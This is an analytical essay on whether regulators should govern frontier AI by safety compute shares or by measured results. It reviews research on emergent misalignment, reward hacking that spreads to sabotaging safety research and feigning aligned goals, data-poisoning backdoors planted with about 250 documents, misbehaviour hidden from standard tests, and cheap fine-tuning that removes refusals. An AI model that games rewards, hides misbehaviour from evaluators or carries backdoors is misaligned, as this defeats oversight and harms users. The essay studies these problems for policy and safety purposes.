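Dean and Larsen's example company could meet a 20% cap on capability research by using all 46 freed percentage points to serve customers, leaving safety research with no more compute than before. It could even close its safety teams and still comply. Under a 5% floor for safety, a company with 100 units of compute could use 5 for safety and 66 for capabilities. If its total grew to 400, it could use 20 for safety and 264 for capabilities, quadrupling its capability research while still complying.

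A cap can also raise the safety share without any new safety work. In the example, "other research" starts at 5.9% of research compute. If it stayed at 4 units while capability research fell to 19, its share would rise to 17%. A regulator who wants to know whether a company is slowing down should therefore look at capability compute directly.

Setting minimum shares of compute for other uses can cap the share left for capability research. If a law reserved 50% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, at most 25% would remain for capabilities. The AI Futures Project's August plan combined minimum shares for customers and safety in this way. Anthropic has mentioned both minimums and caps, though in a more limited form. According to EconoTimes, its examples included reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

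Gan provides some evidence that a floor alone could achieve most of the reduction in risk. In Gan's economic model, a regulator can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. When the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking the compute from customers, and taking more of it early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Of the tested rules that also cut capability research, the best lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

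This weakens the case for a cap less than it seems to, because the model excludes the long delays that some supporters of pacing want. Its regulator must meet a deadline for every advance in capability and limit the services that customers lose. Gan's preferred rule also takes compute from customers, whereas Dean and Larsen's cap gives them more. If safety research can make good use of much more compute, a government might want a floor with or without a cap.

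### Lost benefits

IFP stresses that more capable models could speed up economic growth and help scientists find new cures. Slowing capability research would delay those benefits, and a treatment that arrives a year late would come too late for some patients.

Supporters reply that the compute is not wasted. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute for serving customers rises about two and a half times, so more people could use existing models, or use them for longer and harder tasks. IFP sees great value in spreading existing capabilities more widely. It also thinks that continued rapid progress may require reducing risks, and that the alternative to careful pacing may be a hurried, harsher response, such as a ban on AI data centres.

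The reply works best for benefits that today's models can already provide but that too few people receive. If a discovery needs a more capable model, extra compute for an existing one is a poor substitute. Customers would also have to want that much more service, or some of the chips would sit idle. Gan makes the related point that if completing the current period of rapid progress would greatly improve services for customers, delaying it for safety would mean a large loss to them.

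Whether slowing capability research is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time. A year's delay might be worth the postponed benefits if it produces better safety methods or an international agreement, but it would be much harder to justify if companies build up unused research and then resume.

### Rivals who do not join

A company that caps its own capability research risks losing customers and staff to competitors that do not. Publication could make this worse by showing those competitors how its research is organised. A law could bind every company in one country, but companies abroad could continue as before, and US policymakers worry most about China.

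The AI Futures Project answers that slower American progress leaves Chinese companies less to imitate or steal, and this applies to a cap as well. By Lifland's overhang argument, a cap is also safer in this respect than delaying only training runs, because such a delay would leave American companies with a growing stock of valuable methods to protect.

This answer is incomplete because Chinese companies also do their own research, which a US cap would not slow. A one-year delay could erase much of the US lead unless rivals slowed down too. IFP therefore wants pacing rules that do not systematically put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. It recommends tightening export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models against theft, and helping companies stop rivals from training on the outputs of US models. A larger lead would give the United States more time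 to slow down and more leverage over others.

International agreement would deal with the problem more directly. IFP proposes that the United States use its existing talks on AI with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. The AI Futures Project earlier described a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but in August it suggested that starting at home might be better. Each government would still need to find out how the other country's companies were using their chips, without exposing its own companies' secrets.

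## The case for judging results instead of spending

A floor for safety and a cap on capability research both govern how companies use their chips. Critics object that a regulator could enforce either rule perfectly and still not know whether anyone's models were safe. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure for governing something should rise and fall with that thing.
2. Whether a model behaves safely depends on which methods its developer uses and how well, and only loosely on how much compute they take.
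3. Some vital safety work, such as security, careful review and decisions not to release a model, uses almost no compute.
4. When a number brings rewards, companies inflate it.
5. Regulators should therefore measure how AI systems behave and what harm they cause.

The premises are reasons not to use spending as a measure, but they do not show that results are a better one. Results are better only if regulators can also measure behaviour and harm accurately, and early enough to act. Much of the dispute is about whether regulators can do this.

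### The link between compute and safe behaviour

Capabilities research offers a parallel for the claim that method matters more than compute. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 far outperformed the company's earlier GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after a small amount of training in reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining. The effectiveness of safety training may depend just as much on the method. This is only an analogy, and experiments that change a model's behaviour with very little training are more direct evidence.

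Supporters of a larger safety share often assume that safety compute and results are closely linked. In Gan's economic model, how fast a company learns to make AI safe depends on the share of compute it devotes to safety. Even in that model, extra safety compute helps relatively little if much of the progress happens without dedicated compute, as it might if engineers learned mainly from fixing faults in products.

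Even if the share of compute spent on safety is only loosely linked to safety results, a share near zero is a warning sign, because a company that gives safety almost no compute cannot test its methods on large models. A high share is much weaker evidence that its safety work is going well.

Safety work that uses little compute is easy to underrate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for closer examination and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. The sorting takes compute, but deciding what to do about those 50 mostly takes people's time and judgement. Similarly, protecting a model from theft depends largely on controlling who has access to it.

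If a company finds a fault in a finished model and delays the model's release for three months, the share of compute it spends on safety need not change. Even safety's share of the whole budget, which counts salaries, would miss most of the cost of the delay, which is lost revenue.

Supporters can answer that the safety share can be used alongside other measures. But a compute floor could still do harm if it drew money away from safety work it does not count. A manager with a fixed safety budget would have a reason to cut reviewers to pay for chips.

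The premise about inflated numbers gives critics only limited support, because companies can manipulate test results as well as accounts. In the 1990s, makers of heavy-duty diesel engines programmed them to pass the official emissions test. Volkswagen later did much the same with its cars, and its deception lasted nearly seven years, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Critics therefore need to show that behaviour is harder to fake than spending.

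### Rules on technology, management and performance

The choice between judging spending and judging results is a version of an older problem in regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply.

A technology rule applies when a company acts, and specifies which equipment or methods it must use. For AI, it might require a particular kind of misuse classifier. A management rule applies when the company plans, and requires it to identify hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. A performance rule applies to the outcome and leaves the method to the company. It might allow a model to give dangerous help in response to no more than one in 10,000 test requests.

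Coglianese and Lazer compare the rules by what a regulator can find out at low cost. A performance rule lets companies find the cheapest way to comply, and it suits problems where the regulator can afford to measure the outcome or something closely correlated with it. A technology rule suits an industry whose companies use similar methods that change slowly, because one good solution will fit most of them for years. Where outcomes are hard to measure and methods vary, a management rule may be the best option, since companies know more than the regulator about their own risks.

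A minimum safety share does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It fixes how much of a resource a company must use, as a technology rule might, but lets the company choose the safety work, as a management rule would. A disclosure rule is easier to classify. Coglianese and Lazer treat it as an elementary management rule if it is meant to make managers pay more attention to a problem. If it is meant to inform the public, they regard disclosure as a goal in itself.

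Technology rules suit frontier AI poorly because its methods change so quickly. Performance rules look more promising for common faults, which testers can provoke and count, but weaker for catastrophes. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management rules for AI. They compare such rules to a leash, which works only while someone holds it. A regulator can therefore reject spending as a measure without having to rely on results.

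### Judging results before release

A performance rule can prevent harm only if the regulator sees a bad result before the harm occurs. A general standard is not enough to ensure this. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle, but an inspector could not apply it without knowing which tests a model must pass.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a way to set such tests, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would have to meet a list of specific requirements, each checked by an experiment on the trained model. The paper identifies several difficulties, including writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them. A company might also use an uncertified model internally, which a rule requiring approval for public release would not prevent.

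Results can also govern the pace of development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that basing limits on loss has drawbacks.

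Loss measures capability rather than safety. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of a model's safety training. Two models with the same loss could behave very differently. Under Pachocki's proposal, most of the protection would come from the milestone for understanding and monitoring, which is harder to measure than loss.

### When results are rare, late or hard to see

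The best reply to the critics is that regulators fall back on inputs when they cannot observe outcomes well enough, and catastrophic AI risk may be such a case. A government cannot wait for several catastrophes and then compare companies' records. A model's serious misbehaviour might also appear only months after release, or in situations testers did not think of.

*A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) made a similar objection to Britain's outcome-based approach, warning that letting companies choose their own methods could end in catastrophe because AI was unpredictable and there were no universally accepted standards for measuring its performance.

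Food safety regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, but microbes are hard to detect that way. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the points where they could control contamination, set limits at those points and monitor them. The department also tests samples for bacteria, but it can take only a limited number. Companies must also sometimes ship meat before the results arrive, so the tests supplement the management rule.

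Regulators can measure inputs instead of outcomes when the inputs predict the outcomes closely enough. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, which a regulator can calculate from what a plant burns, without a detector on the chimney. Completely burning a tonne of carbon always produces about 3.7 tonnes of the gas. Nobody has a comparable ratio for safety compute. The reply also has a problem, because if catastrophes are too rare to measure, researchers will struggle to find out how safety compute affects their likelihood.

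A weaker defence of inputs does not need a fixed ratio. Coglianese and Lazer argue that checking a company's "expense and effort" may be enough when the company will benefit from acting on what it learns. In their model, C is the cost of studying a hazard and M is the company's gain from acting on the findings. Without regulation, the company will study the hazard if its expected gain, E(M), is greater than C, and act if M turns out to be positive.

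Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to a company. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will not do the study if it costs $150,000. If a regulator requires the study and it finds the change, the company will adopt the change without further pressure. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this logic. It requires companies to plan how to use less of these chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

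A safety floor could work in the same way for faults that annoy customers, since a company would gladly use any fix its researchers found. It would do much less if the research showed that the company should delay a profitable model. M would then be negative for the company, however large the benefit to the public, and a regulator would have to make the company act on the research.

But making companies act on their findings can discourage them from looking for problems. Suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator would make the company fix for $2 million. The expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, before counting the cost of the study. This may be the strongest reason to keep some kind of input rule, because requiring a set amount of safety research would fund investigations that a company might otherwise avoid. The regulator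 would still have to check that the research was serious and that the company acted on it.

### Two companies

Suppose companies A and B have the same amount of research compute and train similar models. Without further safety work, each model would delete files without permission in 100 of every 10,000 tasks. A spends 2% of its research compute on a method that reduces that number to 10. B spends 20% on a method that makes no difference.

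| Measure or rule | Company A | Company B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | 2% | 20% | B |
| Minimum share of 5% | Breaks the rule | Complies | B |
| Test on 10,000 tasks | About 10 failures | About 100 failures | A |
| Harm per task after release | One tenth of B's | Ten times A's | A |
| Review of each company's safety management | Can show that its method works | Cannot show that its method works | A |

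The 5% floor would penalise A for its efficiency, like the nuclear builder with cheaper safety equipment. A technology rule could help or hurt, depending on which method the regulator required. If the regulator required B's method, A would have to pay for training that does nothing.

The test identifies the safer model before release. Harm records do so only after customers have lost files, and comparing them requires knowing how many tasks each model was given. If A's customers gave its model ten times as many tasks, the two companies would have about the same number of incidents.

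The management review supports A only if the rule makes companies test their methods and the inspectors understand the results. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 US government report which found that food inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge companies' plans for controlling contamination.

Now suppose the failure is catastrophic and much rarer, happening once in a million tasks with B's model and once in ten million with A's. In a test of 10,000 tasks, B's model would have a 99% chance of a perfect score and A's 99.9%, so the regulator would probably see a tie. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, the regulator would need about three million realistic tasks without a failure. Even A's model would fail that test about a quarter of the time.

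The safety share would not help here either, because it would still favour B. To tell the companies apart, a regulator would need to know why A's method works and whether it also prevents less serious failures that are common enough to count.

The AI Futures Project's worry about long-term research also applies to testing today's models. If part of B's 20% went to research that produces a much better method next year, the test results would not reflect it. The safety share would include the compute spent on that research, but it would include wasted compute in the same way.

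### Questions that evidence can help to answer

The choice between spending and results partly depends on how much uncertainty people will accept and how far they trust companies. But evidence can help with these questions:

- How much compute does it take to make a model behave more safely?
- How easily can later fine-tuning undo that change?
- How much additional safety does more safety compute buy?
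- Can an auditor reliably distinguish safety compute from capability compute?
- How do companies behave when a spending share becomes a promise or a legal requirement?
- Do other indicators track danger better than the safety share, and early enough for regulators to act?

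## How little training it takes to change behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers made GPT-3 much more helpful with a small amount of extra training. GPT-3 had been trained to predict text, and it sometimes continued a user's request instead of carrying it out. To turn it into InstructGPT, the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked competing answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model more likely to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scored highly.

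Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Fine-tuning it on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60.

reinforcement learning alone: 60 ÷ 3,640 = 1.6%

with the fine-tuning: (60 + 4.9) ÷ 3,640 = 1.8%

Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus three points. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

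These ratings mostly measured how well the model did what customers asked, which is only part of safety. On tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), but it was no less biased. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to write something toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The safety share of the run could be between almost nothing and 1.8%, depending on how much of this training counts as safety work.

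### Small doses with wide effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave much worse. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

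Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect when they fine-tuned models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples. They think a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them villains, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villains. If so, the fine-tuning needs little compute because the model has already learned these characters in pretraining.

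If each of the 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), the whole set would contain 3 million tokens. Pretraining a model on 10 trillion tokens would use more than three million times as many.

The effect is less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen after the fact because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

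*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, even when fine-tuning adjusts only a tiny add-on to the model. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes a lot when a different AI judge grades the same answers. Some of the disagreement may come from the training data, since Wang and colleagues saw more misalignment after training on bad advice than on insecure code.

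In these experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, with the same settings, so the two runs took roughly the same compute. They then measured how much worse the insecure version behaved. The comparison matters for the safety share because someone who saw only the compute could not have told which run had produced the misaligned model.

The length of training also mattered. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the task after about 1,000 examples (eight of 40 steps) and was still behaving well, so less training would have produced a safer model.

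A small amount of training can also improve behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, with a score of 0.5%.

Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chat transcripts, in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, reduced "agentic misalignment" (harmful actions, such as blackmail, by a model working as an agent) to zero on its tests. The OpenAI paper *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't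 cover.

The same training method can reduce one fault and worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven ways of training a model to respond similarly to related inputs. They used 108 models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave in known ways. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked), but it made the models more sycophantic. A company could count this training as safety compute without knowing whether it had improved the model overall.

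### A changed instruction

A small change to training can limit the harm from reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by cheating. A coding model might, for example, stop a program before the tests run, so that nothing can fail. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models which learned such tricks in the company's own training environments also began to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' aims and reason about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misalignment, although they still cheated on the coding tasks.

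Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It plausibly works because a model that has permission to break a rule learns only the trick, rather than learning to be a rule-breaker. Adding a sentence or two to the training prompt takes almost no compute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that preventing the hacking and giving the model more varied safety training also worked in Anthropic's experiment.

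Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They trained it for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. Across five runs, models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With the changed instruction, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

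They also tried a much larger intervention, training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 artificial documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to absorb the message and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models trained with neither the documents nor the changed instruction. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

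In this experiment, two sentences had an effect that 200 million tokens of documents did not. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. In a separate test, about 59 million tokens were enough to teach the model a new link between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning. They tested only one model, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have worked.

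Evidence on the changed instruction is mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Average misalignment was highest when the instruction asked the model to hack, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But the rates were low and the error bars wide, and one of the three researchers agreed that the instruction experiments were hard to interpret.

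Other studies tested whether the instruction stops the cheating itself after training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, when their prompts included one extra line, and almost never once the line was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained this way still cheated in 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the test instructions. They also lost most of the accuracy gain that reinforcement learning normally brings. A fix that takes little compute and works in one setting may therefore need testing again in the next, which also takes compute.

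### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In all these experiments, the amount of compute did not predict the result well. Research on data poisoning raises a more specific problem with using shares as a measure. An attacker poisons a model by planting documents in its training data, for example to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase is in the prompt. In earlier work, researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

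Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

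The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model, even though the share was about 22 times smaller.

A rule based on a share, such as a limit on poisoned text of 0.001% of training data, would therefore protect some models and not others.

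| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned documents allowed | About 70 | About 1,550 |
| Compared with the experiments | Fewer than the 100 that failed | Six times the 250 that worked |

A share is a good measure when the effect depends on a ratio, as the taste of a soup depends on the ratio of salt to water. Here the effect depended only on the numerator. If safety training worked the same way, a fixed number of good examples would be enough however large the model became. A minimum share would then force companies to add training that achieved nothing, and a falling share would not be a warning sign.

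But that assumption is very uncertain, because a backdoor is one simple response to one phrase, while safe behaviour has to hold across millions of different requests. A developer has to find and close as many weaknesses as possible, because an attacker needs only one. The number of safety examples may also have to grow to cover more varied capabilities.

The poisoning result also has limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, so the rest of the data still had some effect. However, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

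Emergent misalignment may follow a different rule. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the share of bad examples needed to produce misalignment on their tests was between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. They kept the total at 6,000 examples, so the number of bad examples rose with the share, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### Operations from different stages do not add up

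Even a precise count of safety operations would combine work from different stages of training, where the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o shows this for capabilities. Reasoning training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 at its highest setting, and the score on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that this training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o.

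The size of that effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's compute figure is a best guess, as is its assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from letting o1 use more compute on each answer. In a second example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used relatively more compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, about a fifth as much as on pretraining. The training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 10% to 71%.

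The training stages also depend on each other. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained model, so pretraining still contributes substantially. InstructGPT's additional training, the 1.8%, likewise drew on what GPT-3 had already learned.

Experiments with alignment midtraining show the same problem for safety. Alignment midtraining means training a model on documents about how an AI should behave, after pretraining and before fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 cases in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

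The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The paper puts the changed examples at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. On either figure, the midtraining was thousands of times larger, yet it did not keep the model following the charter. If a company counted both kinds of training as safety compute, the midtraining would make up almost all of the total.

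The earlier documents can still matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Baines and colleagues also found this when their fine-tuning examples were ambiguous. The effect of midtraining therefore depends on the fine-tuning that follows, so no fixed ratio can convert operations in one stage into equivalent operations in the other.

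Some of the relevant compute also falls outside the training run. Epoch AI points out that common ways of counting compute leave out reward models and sometimes the generation of artificial training data. Safety training often uses both. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, for example, two of Anthropic's Claude models planned and wrote the 56,000 documents before the training began.

### The cost of finding a recipe

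Together, these experiments are strong evidence that safety's share of a single training run is a poor predictor of how the model will behave. They don't show that safety research takes few resources, because finding a training method can take far more than using it, just as a drug that costs pennies to manufacture can require years of expensive trials.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The poisoning study therefore used roughly 3 × 10^16 operations to process the 250 poisoned documents in the largest model, and 2.5 × 10^23 to pretrain all 72 models. The pretraining total is several million times larger, and about 80% of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Someone had to run these experiments to learn that the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their percentage, but an attacker could use that result without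 repeating them.

InstructGPT's figures are incomplete in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data and running all the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but they do not give the fraction. The figures also exclude the earlier research on learning from human feedback, which began with simple robots and Atari games.

The gap could be wide enough to reverse a judgment about a company. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If safety training took 1.8% of those runs, as InstructGPT's extra training did relative to pretraining, and there was no other safety work, safety would have received about 0.2% of research compute. If developing the safety training methods had taken 100 times as much compute as applying them, safety would have received about 18%. Both scenarios are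 invented, and safety's share of the final runs is 1.8% in both.

Anthropic's account of its own safety training suggests that effective training can be hard to find even when little of it is needed. After releasing Claude 4, the company knew it had to improve, but it did not know at first what was causing the failures or which kinds of training would carry over to situations it had not tested. The transcripts about ethical dilemmas were one of the things that worked, but the size of that dataset does not show how many other ideas the researchers tried.

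Some useful training recipes may take little compute to find. Jose and Stastny needed only short training runs on an open-weight model. If most safety problems could be studied this way, researchers outside the big companies could do much of the work, and the companies would need little compute for it. But Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so someone who experimented only on small models might have concluded that there was no problem to fix. At least some experiments have to use models close in size to those in use, which takes a lot of compute. How much such research improves safety is a separate question.

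### Behaviour on tests and in use

Most of the evidence that a little training can fix bad behaviour comes from tests with fixed questions, and a model can pass these tests while still having the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined several popular remedies using prompts that resembled the original bad training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to behave badly on questions that involved fish, including questions unrelated to recipes.

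They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Even after further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, models trained on insecure code could look safe on the usual tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained such cues. Wang and colleagues judged their repair on standard questions, so it may have been less complete than it appeared.

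Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. In *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the papers that introduced the method, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models behaved well by default, but a suitable prompt could fairly easily bring the bad behaviour back. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes (2026) in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

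Africa and Holmes propose another fix that takes little compute, which replaces the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. The token takes up about 20 kilobytes. In one test, it cut the rate of misaligned answers from 32% to 0.1% when users tried to bring the behaviour back. But it failed against sycophancy and harassment, and they conclude that the token hides the harmful behaviour without deleting it.

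Baines and colleagues had the same difficulty with their shipping model. One version followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, but both endorsed it about equally often in conversation. Jose and Stastny report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also found that gains from midtraining often faded after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

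These remedies may still be worth using, because Dubiński and colleagues found that they often reduced misbehaviour even when the prompt contained cues. They also found that inoculation prompting left less misbehaviour when models trained on their own answers. But the experiments measure how much compute it takes to pass a particular test. Making a model behave well wherever people use it may take much more, and nobody has published a figure for that.

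### Data that would settle the point

Companies could provide much of the missing evidence by testing how much safety training a model needs. A developer could train copies of a model with a tenth of the usual amount of safety training, the usual amount and ten times as much, then repeat the test at several model sizes. If the number of examples needed stayed the same as models grew, safety training would resemble data poisoning, and requiring a fixed share of the training run for safety would make no sense. A share would be a reasonable measure if the number grew in step with pretraining.

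The developer would have to test the copies on more than standard questions. Useful tests would include prompts that resemble the training data, tasks that take many steps, and a sample of real use in which harmful actions are counted per million tasks. Outside evaluators could keep some tests secret so that the developer could not train for them.

To find out how much work a safety recipe took to develop, the company would need to record the compute used for each safety method in a released model, including failed experiments, synthetic data, reward models and testing. It should report human hours separately. A particularly informative number would be the compute used to find and check a method divided by the compute used to apply it in the final run. If that ratio were small and stable across several generations of models, recipes that take little compute to apply would be good evidence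 that safety research needs little compute too. If it were in the hundreds, or rose with each generation, a company could use a tiny share of its training compute for safety and still need a large share of its research compute to develop the methods.

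## How easily later fine-tuning undoes safety training

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can undo much of its safety training, usually with very little compute. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model that normally refuses harmful requests, on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two steps (each a small adjustment to the model's parameters) and 87.9% after six.

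People can also undo safety training by accident. Qi and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could weaken the model's refusals, and it might not notice unless it repeated the safety tests.

Open-weight models were still easy to alter at the end of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that basic techniques cheaply remove their trained refusals. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist fine-tuning. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common set of tests for such safeguards, their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning intended to remove them. When other researchers test the safeguards, the best withstand several hundred steps.

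### Why so few steps are enough

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly makes the model begin with a refusal, rather than making harmful text less likely throughout the reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

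To measure how deep the training went, they took a set of harmful answers and compared the safety-trained model with the pretrained model it came from. At each position in an answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

divergence = Σ p(w) × log[p(w) ÷ q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to w as the next token, q(w) is the pretrained model's probability for w, and Σ means summing over every possible token. The divergence is zero if the models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had barely changed how the model would continue a harmful answer once it had begun one.

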